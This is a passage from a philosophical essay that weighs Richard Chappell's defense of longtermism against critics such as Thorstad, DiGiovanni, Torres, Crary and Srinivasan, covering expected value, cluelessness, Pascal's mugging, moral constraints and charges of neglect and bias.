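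Chappell adds a further condition in a parenthesis, that no comparably credible scenario with the values reversed should cancel out the high stakes. When a reader pressed him on this in December 2025, he distinguished the stakes a scenario contributes from the net total. A 1 percent chance of an enormous gain is a large consideration by itself, but other possibilities might still outweigh it. Anyone who thinks a long future is as likely to be terrible as wonderful can accept his point about unlikely models and still see no net benefit in survival.

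The principle can also justify causes that compete with reducing existential risk. Chappell applies it to Tyler Cowen's claim that economic growth compounds over the very long run, and to a paper by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. In the standard economic models they examine, a disaster that destroys capital as well as people can permanently shrink the population, so rebuilding might do as much for the future as preventing extinction. Chappell welcomes this, but it makes the principle less useful for choosing between causes. When several causes have some chance of enormous value, we have to compare those chances, which requires the detailed estimates the principle seemed to let us avoid.

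### The dispute over nontrivial probabilities

Thorstad answered on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 26, 2025). He accuses Chappell and other longtermists of a "nontrivial probability gambit". He says that when a claim is criticized as implausible and poorly supported, they assign it a modest probability without much new evidence, and then point out that a modest probability is all they need.

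Thorstad first objects that anyone could claim a non-negligible probability for any scenario about the far future in this way. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks nobody should give this scenario a probability of 1 percent, and he would readily go below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless strong claims about the far future are incompatible with each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who wants to give one of them a larger probability therefore needs an argument for it.

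The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims. In the versions that produce very large values, risk is 10 to 20 percent this century, falls within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stays low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad says it is not obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even one in 10¹⁵.

He adds that longtermists use the move repeatedly, for population sizes and disputed moral theories as well as for risk. Each use lowers the expected payoff. If an enormous payoff depends on three independent claims, each with a 1 percent probability, its probability is only one in a million. In the example above, a gain of 200 centuries would shrink to 0.0002 centuries.

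Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his post explained how expected value works and used 1 percent only as an illustration. He was criticizing the "best model fallacy", in which someone picks the most likely model and calculates as if it were certain. Thorstad had written that the hypothesis was probably false and that its supporting arguments were inconclusive, without saying that a small credence might be enough to save the longtermist's conclusion. Thorstad answered on December 29 that academic readers already know uncertainty matters, and that he leaves probabilities out of papers so that readers can make up their own minds.

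Chappell has the stronger case about what the paper says. *High risk, low reward* moves from doubts about the hypothesis to doubts about astronomical value without saying how low a credence the second step requires. David Mathers, a commenter who was sure Thorstad understood the point, checked the paper and conceded that it does not clearly say so. But Thorstad's challenge to supply evidence still stands. Chappell says he finds Shulman's case for lasting safety plausible and has nothing distinctive to add to it, so his defense relies on Shulman's argument at this step.

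It is also unclear who has the burden of proof. In the same exchange, Chappell objects that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and asks everyone else to justify theirs. For example, Chappell finds it extremely implausible to rule out interstellar settlement within the next two millennia. Mathers gives a better reason for treating perils and carols differently. People generally want to avoid mass death and probably always will, so they have a lasting motive to make the world safer, but hardly anyone wants endless carols. This makes a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ look much too low for the general idea that risk might fall and stay down, though it doesn't settle whether the credence should be 1 percent or one in 10,000.

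### Whether safety could last

A reader posting as tobycrisford raised a different difficulty in a comment on Chappell's October post. Suppose Ann gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10 percent and Bob gives it 10⁻²⁰. Bob sounds absurdly overconfident, but Ann can sound overconfident too when asked a different question. Humanity can have a good chance of reaching the far future only if the risk in almost every century along the way is extremely small. So if Ann is asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century from now, if it survives until then, she may have to give a vanishingly small probability.

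Chappell replied that the risk could be one in 1,000 in the 50th century and halve every century after that. The reader pointed out that it would then be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th century, which again seems to require more confidence than anyone should have. But on October 26, two days after raising the objection, the reader withdrew it because the risk could instead fall as 1/N, where N is the number of the century. That rate seems reasonable, because surviving N centuries is evidence that the typical risk is below about 1/N.

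For example, suppose the risk in century N is 1/(N + 1). The chance of surviving the first N centuries is then ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1). The expected number of centuries survived is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. Ann can reach this result without claiming more certainty about any century than the record up to that point supports.

The reader was right to withdraw the objection, but the example supports longtermism less than its infinite sum suggests. The sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 13 centuries of expected survival over the first million centuries. If the risk in each century were half as large, the total over the same period would be more than 2,200 centuries. So believing in lasting safety need not involve ridiculous confidence, but the size of the expected future still depends on details that nobody knows. The reader also kept a separate worry about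 letting small chances of huge stakes dominate our decisions.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of that worry is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to help an astronomical number of people in return. You don't believe the promise, but if you give it any fixed probability above zero, the stranger can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Critics suspect that longtermists are in the victim's position.

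Chappell refuses the mugger because he gives the promise a vanishingly low credence. In a later comment, he says he is inclined to treat astronomical stakes in such cases as implying "proportionately negligible probability", so the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. He finds scenarios in which humanity survives and becomes safe far more credible than the mugger's story, though he accepts that people may reasonably disagree about how credible those scenarios are.

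The distinction is sensible because we know of ways a war or a pandemic could kill very large numbers of people, but of nothing that would give a mugger magical powers. But the rule Chappell uses against muggers also limits longtermists' appeals to large numbers. Suppose the later risk were 10⁻⁸ per century instead of 10⁻⁴. The gain from our action would rise from 200 centuries to 2 million. If our credence in this safer future should fall in the same proportion, from 1 percent to one in a million, it still adds two centuries to the expected gain. A longtermist who reasons this way can still make a case from moderately optimistic futures, but spectacular ones don't make it stronger.

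### Cluelessness

The argument so far depends on our being able to tell which actions help. Cluelessness is the claim that nobody can reasonably judge whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. The philosopher James Lenman used it against consequentialism. In *The cluelessness objection*, a chapter of the utilitarianism textbook, Chappell (2023) replies that near-term expected value can still guide us. If we know nothing about an action's remote effects, they count neither for nor against it, so saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved.

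In 2025 he extended this reply to longtermism. We may give some credence to the view that the far future is completely unpredictable, and some to the view that peace and good government are more likely to help the far future than to harm it. He thinks we should then act on the second view, because the first gives us no reason to do anything.

Anthony DiGiovanni, the author of a series of essays on cluelessness, objected the same day. DiGiovanni grants that the reply may work for someone who assigns a precise probability to everything and expects the unknown effects to average out to zero. But many defenders of cluelessness use imprecise credences. They think our evidence often supports a range of probabilities and gives us no reason to pick one, so an action's expected value may also be a range.

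Suppose the unknown effects of a donation are worth anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, depending on which reasonable probabilities we use. Adding a known benefit of 1 gives a range from −999 to +1,001, so we still can't tell whether to donate. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The same problem affects Chappell's mixture of views. If we give half our credence to the view with this range and half to a view on which the donation is worth +10, the total runs from −495 to +505, and we are still clueless about whether to donate.

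In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a fuller version called the unawareness argument. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. Our picture of the consequences is always too coarse to give us such a reason in either direction, partly because there are possibilities we have never thought of. So no action, including work to prevent extinction, is ever justifiably better than another on these grounds.

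Chappell responded in "Hard Questions Aren't Hopeless: Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness", which he wrote during EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 17 to 23, 2026). He grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best. For example, clearing forests for factory farms might reduce suffering by reducing the number of insects, and he doesn't know how credible that is. But someone with better evidence might reasonably answer a hard question that we haven't answered yet. Cluelessness in the philosophical sense means that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated, and Chappell finds this claim far too strong.

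Chappell compares DiGiovanni's argument to skepticism about the external world. We may be unable to refute the skeptic's argument, but we can be more confident that its conclusion is wrong than that all its premises are right. Likewise, Chappell thinks we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad for the world, and he would sooner reject one of DiGiovanni's premises than give up that expectation. He adds that a precise probability may be correct even if we don't know how to choose it. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good invisible ones.

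A commenter challenged Chappell by imagining an "Anti-Richard", who thinks nuclear war would be good in the long run because the survivors would be more careful, or because aliens with better values might replace us. The commenter asked why we should trust Chappell's judgment over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle such questions, in philosophy or anywhere else, and that we have to judge the claims themselves. The commenter replied that we do have independent grounds for trusting some judgments. People who thought it was safe to jump off cliffs died, so evolution has favored the belief that it is dangerous, but nothing has ever corrected our beliefs about the total consequences of a nuclear war until the end of time.

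This is a serious problem for the comparison with skepticism, because it explains how someone could trust ordinary judgments and still suspend judgment about the whole future. DiGiovanni has also since clarified that the argument does not depend on our knowing nothing about remote effects. We know of many important considerations on both sides but have no good way to weigh them against each other. Chappell's reply to Lenman works when we have no evidence about remote effects, but not when our evidence conflicts.

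The nuclear war example has another weakness. In the *Cluelessness critiques week discussion thread*, DiGiovanni warns against confusing the claim that we should not commit atrocities, all things considered, with the claim that their overall consequences are bad. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, but we may accept it because atrocities wrong their victims, without having added up their effects on the entire future. Longtermists can't give that explanation when they say it is better to work on preventing AI misalignment than to study an obscure branch of philosophy, because the advantage of the AI work is supposed to lie in its consequences.

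Chappell still has a reply that does not require precise probabilities. DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on treating one action as better only if every reasonable set of probabilities favors it. Magnus Vinding, one of the prizewinners in the Forum's essay competition, objected that a single set that does not favor the action can then turn a clear preference into no preference, and proposed degrees of preference instead. According to the *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the judges, who included DiGiovanni, read 76 essays and did not significantly change their minds. One judge doubted that we could define the range of reasonable probabilities clearly enough for degrees of preference to help. But it is also hard to accept that support from nearly every reasonable set counts for nothing, and Chappell needs only some support for the claim that survival is better than extinction.

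Even if DiGiovanni is right, cluelessness does not favor malaria charities over work to reduce existential risk. Saving lives today changes the size of later populations and how many animals people farm, and a participant in the discussion thread noted that researchers on cluelessness widely doubt whether such charities do good overall. To prefer them, a critic would need an additional rule such as bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest.

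## The charges of dangerous ideology and neglect of present needs

Torres, Crary and Srinivasan worry less about whether longtermists' calculations are correct than about what people will do if they believe them. When Chappell replied to Torres by name, he addressed the badness of extinction, so he answers Torres's charges below only indirectly.

### Vast stakes as an excuse for atrocity

Torres fears that if the future contains enough value, people could justify almost any harm to protect it. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres endorses an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In it, the CIA learns that a madman somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody can find him, so the US president considers killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

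A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's 83 million inhabitants. But if extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, the expected loss is 100 million lives, which exceeds Germany's population, so a total utilitarian who considered only this calculation would order the attack on Germany.

Chappell answers that effective altruists can keep moral constraints against harming some people to help others. Someone who chooses a well-paid career to donate more can still refuse to become a hitman, however many lives the donations would save. He considers such cases a distraction, much as asking whether to steal from the rich like Robin Hood would distract from deciding whether to give more to the poor.

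So a longtermist need not favor the attack, though constraints might not always rule it out. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think a large enough disaster can override them, so it might be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million. Counting trillions of possible lives could make the stakes large enough in almost any case. A longtermist could avoid this by holding that possible lives give us reasons to spend money and effort, but never count towards overriding anyone's rights. Chappell's view leaves room for such a rule, though his paper doesn't state one.

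One of Torres's own examples supports the rule. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. Torres says that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to save his victims under idealized conditions, but that torturing Suzy would never be permissible. Anyone who counts only total well-being has to treat the two cases alike. Someone who believes in rights can say that Joey will murder people, whereas Suzy violates no one's rights as long as she doesn't sterilize anyone by force.

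Torres and Chappell may disagree less here than they appear to. In the same reply, Torres accepts the label "longtermist" as long as it doesn't mean someone who could find reasons to bomb Germany, a description that doesn't fit Chappell if he adopts firm constraints.

Utilitarians can't appeal to constraints as basic principles, but Chappell says in a footnote that they still have practical reasons to respect ordinary moral norms. An obvious one is that people who talk themselves into atrocities are usually wrong about the benefits. Suppose 100 leaders each become convinced that a massacre would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. Five are right, 75 leave the risk unchanged, and 20 each raise it by one in a million by starting a war. Together they have raised the risk by 15 in a million and killed their victims, so they would have done better to follow the rule against massacres.

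This is a good reason for a utilitarian president to distrust the calculation about Germany. It is a weaker reply to Torres's fear of fanatics, because fanatics don't distrust their calculations. It also makes the wrongness of the massacre depend on how often such leaders are mistaken, and most people think the massacre would be wrong anyway.

### People who are suffering now

Torres also charges that longtermists would abandon the poor. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of the 10²³ people who could exist if humanity colonized the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy. That percentage is 10 billion people, so Torres says longtermists would obviously choose to benefit the future people.

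The comparison depends on what "benefiting" means. If the 10 billion will exist whatever we do, they are strangers who live later, and helping them instead of a billion others isn't obviously heartless, though we might still choose the billion because they are so badly off. If the benefit is coming into existence, Chappell's extra weight for existing people applies. With the invented weight of one hundredth used earlier, 10 billion possible people count as 100 million living ones, so ending the poverty of a billion is clearly better. Torres also assumes that we can deliver the distant benefit, which Thorstad and DiGiovanni dispute.

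Torres has better evidence in what longtermists have written. Bostrom once warned against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and Singer objected that this was harsh language for helping the global poor. Bostrom also described disasters from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, pointed out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that his next sentence suggests viewing both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters as unimaginably bad. Torres replied that this phrase has almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, whereas the idea of existential risk has a great deal. Torres is right that the phrase doesn't settle the matter, since someone can call a famine unimaginably bad and never give any money to relieve it.

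Chappell first compares the charge of neglect to a complaint about foreign aid, whose critics ask how anyone can think about distant countries when there is a homeless person in front of them. He also argues that whenever resources are limited, somebody goes without help. A chief executive of Oxfam GB once said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell imagines that Oxfam could educate either 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would then leave 900 more children without school.

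The argument works for schools because every child left out exists and misses something. It also applies to preventing a pandemic that would kill people now alive, but it applies less easily to the trillions who might never be born, since we can't abandon someone who never exists. To include them, Chappell has to rely on his earlier claim that their lives would make the world better.

The cost-benefit argument in Shulman and Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" avoids this problem because it counts only people already alive. If the argument succeeds, a government that prepares for pandemics or tries to prevent nuclear war isn't sacrificing its present citizens for future people.

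How far this helps depends on what else the money could buy. A program that cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.01 percentage points saves 34,000 expected lives in the United States and 800,000 worldwide. If the US government will pay $10 million to save one American life, roughly what its agencies assume, the program is worth up to $340 billion to it. But a donor who could save a life for $5,000 by fighting malaria could save 800,000 people for $4 billion, as long as the charities could absorb that much money. So if the program costs $50 billion and we count only living people, the government should fund it, but the donor should fund malaria prevention instead because it would save more lives for the same money.

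The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR means "global catastrophic risk") raises a similar doubt. Its writer suspects that preventing an AI catastrophe may be too hard to compete with other ways of helping people alive today, but hasn't done the calculation. The writer also asks why effective altruists would still give to global health if preventing catastrophe helped these people more. Shulman and Thornley's argument therefore supports government spending on safety better than it supports a donor's decision to move money from malaria to existential risk. To justify that decision, the donor may well need to count the interests of future generations.

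Chappell has also suggested dividing one's giving into three "buckets", one for purely reducing suffering, one for reliably increasing what humanity can do, and one for long shots with enormous potential impact. He thinks separate buckets make sense when we feel a tension between different kinds of values, and he would add a fourth only if another deep principle were at stake. Causes then compete only within their own bucket, so famine relief doesn't lose all its funding to a long shot with a higher expected value.

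This answers the charge of neglect more directly than the comparison with foreign aid does. But the scheme protects the poor only if enough money goes into the buckets that help them. A billionaire could follow it and still put 98 percent into long shots and 1 percent into each of the other buckets.

### Supporters, race and disability

Some critics dislike longtermism because of who supports it. Chappell mentions Musk's endorsement and replies that guilt by association is no way to assess ideas, since "Hitler's vegetarianism gives us no reason to torture animals." This answers anyone who rejects longtermism merely because Musk praised it, but it doesn't address Torres's main evidence of bias, which is a piece of longtermist reasoning.

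The reasoning comes from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. Beckstead notes that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may do more for later generations. It therefore seems plausible to him that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres argues that these lines could be used to support white supremacy.

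Balwit replies that Beckstead considers the two lives equally valuable in themselves and compares only their effects on other people. While writing the thesis, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty, out of an income of about $20,000 a year. Other things are also not equal, because donations go much further in poor countries. If saving a life costs $5,000 in one country and $5 million in another, saving the second life would have to do a thousand times as much good in total to be the better use of money. Even if the richer person's influence on the future were 50 times as great, the money should go to the poor country.

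Torres answers that the conclusion follows from the thesis's main argument and is not a stray remark. Balwit is right about where to donate, but Torres has a point about the principle. If saving the two people cost the same, Beckstead's reasoning would imply saving the rich one. The extra weight Chappell gives to existing people wouldn't change that, because both exist.

Chappell cannot reject this kind of reasoning altogether. In a note on the Oxfam example, he allows that a small core of educated citizens might greatly improve a country's prospects, in which case we should reconsider which children to help. If such effects matter in South Sudan, Beckstead can appeal to them too. But a beneficentrist can also give priority to the worst off, which would favor the poorer person unless the difference in effects was very large. Beckstead may also be wrong about the effects. If inequality makes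 the world less stable, saving lives in poor countries could be better for later generations.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a broader charge against transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL and trace to the first wave of eugenics. In *The rise of end times fascism* (2025), the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor cite this claim and add that effective altruism and longtermism are "shot through with dangerous racial, ableist and gender biases" about who is worth saving.

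An idea can have ugly origins and still be true. People within the bundle also disagree about important things. Klein and Taylor themselves report that the investor Marc Andreessen has embraced "effective accelerationism", the pursuit of technology without guardrails, instead of effective altruism. Longtermists who fear AI want nearly the opposite.

Chappell responded to Klein and Taylor's sentence in an online comment with a criticism of his own. He recalled that a left-wing philosophy professor at Princeton had invited him to respond to her critique of effective altruism as ableist. She objected that effective altruists don't guarantee funding for disability accommodations when other ways of helping people are more cost-effective. Chappell thinks such a guarantee would itself violate equal consideration, because it would favor select groups and be unfair to the global poor.

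Chappell successfully answers the demand he describes. If the same money would help many more people elsewhere, those people can fairly ask why they should come second. But the way we measure benefits can also introduce bias. Suppose two patients need the same life-saving operation, and one of them will remain disabled afterwards. If we score a year of the disabled patient's life at 0.7 and a year of the other's at 1, we will save the other patient first, and the disabled patient can reasonably complain of not being given equal consideration. Chappell doesn't address that complaint in his comment.

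### Structural injustice and political critique

Crary objects that effective altruists do harm even when they mean well. Crary describes the movement as a kingmaker among charities and says that groups it considers ineffective lose their funding. In an essay with Gruen and Adams, Crary adds that the movement can't address deep structural injustices because its methods can't quantify them.

Chappell asks why we can't estimate the harms of racism if we can make rough estimates of the harm of human extinction. He argues that if the critics' total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is the better bet, effective altruists should support that work by their own principles. If it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. This evidence need not come from randomized trials. Someone who thinks civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite that record in favor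 of similar activism today.

The dilemma is sound as a point about principles, but the evidence people have depends partly on what they look for. A funder who pays for a hundred studies of mosquito nets and none of tenants' unions will find the case for nets much clearer. Chappell says anyone who recognizes a bias towards measurable results has to correct for it. He mostly leaves aside questions about the movement itself, such as whether funders actually do this.

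Discussing Srinivasan's example of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, Chappell also says it would be indefensible to pass up saving a life for a gamble that you don't think is clearly positive in expectation. Longtermists have to meet the same standard. Chappell thinks they do, because he finds it reasonable to expect that survival is better than extinction, but DiGiovanni would say that a donor who funds AI safety instead of saving a child is taking such a gamble.

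Srinivasan wants critics to ask which structures a movement reinforces and whom it empowers or silences. Chappell is cautious about this for two reasons. He thinks we should start with a strong presumption in favor of truth and be very skeptical of "noble lies" about morality. He also thinks political judgments are especially prone to bias, and he finds it suspicious that people who aren't utilitarians suddenly want to suppress true principles because of their consequences.

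This misdescribes Chappell's opponents. Crary thinks the principles of effective altruism are mistaken, and so is not asking anyone to hide a truth. In the same foreword, Srinivasan credits many effective altruists with a real commitment to a better world but worries that they will ignore what activists have to tell them. She can say this openly without recommending any lies.

### Defending principles when the subject is conduct

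Chappell sets aside how actual effective altruists behave because each of us has to decide how to live, and we don't have to copy them. That is a good answer for someone deciding where to donate. It doesn't help a university deciding whether to accept a longtermist's money, or a voter wondering how much influence longtermists should have over AI policy, because they need to know how longtermists behave in practice.

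Torres put the funding committed to effective altruist causes at $46.1 billion and argued that people who question the basic framework will never get any of it. Chappell notes that effective altruist organizations ran a contest that paid $120,000 for the best criticisms. The contest is some evidence of openness, but its organizers could reward criticism of their priorities without funding anyone who rejects their framework. One of the main questions Chappell's political critics want to discuss is whether reliance on a few billionaires distorts the movement, which he says in a footnote is beyond the scope of his paper.

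Chappell is also less strict about conduct when it supports his side, as with the contest and the large donations he cites. He suggests that wealthy academics have an incentive to prefer moral views that reward "saying the right things over opening their wallets". That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't refute their arguments, just as Musk's endorsement doesn't refute longtermism.

### Whether malaria charities can defend longtermism

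Chappell's most serious counter-charge is that denouncing effective altruism kills people. In 2023 he cited an estimate that the charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a child's life for every $5,000 they receive. At that rate, if a critic talks one person out of a career that would have let them give an extra $50,000 a year, about ten people die each year who would otherwise have lived. The number would be about six at $8,000 per life and 14 at $3,500.

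Chappell concludes that political opponents of effective altruism have "very likely caused the deaths of a great many children". He means only that those children would have lived if the critics had kept quiet. The sums at stake are large. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, gave GiveWell $350 million in 2022, enough to save 70,000 lives at $5,000 each. But Chappell doesn't show that critics have reduced donations, or by how much.

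The counter-charge applies best to people who attack effective altruism as a whole, as Crary did in 2021 and Torres was doing by 2026. It doesn't work as a defense of longtermism. If a reader of Torres's earlier essays moved $50,000 a year from existential risk research to malaria charities, then by Chappell's own figures Torres would have helped save ten people a year.

Chappell could reply that the research would have done more good. He says people widely judge effective altruism's more speculative causes to be even more cost-effective in expectation than GiveWell's charities. But for existential risk, that judgment depends on how much future lives count and how likely we are to protect them. A critic of longtermism has already rejected one or both of those estimates.
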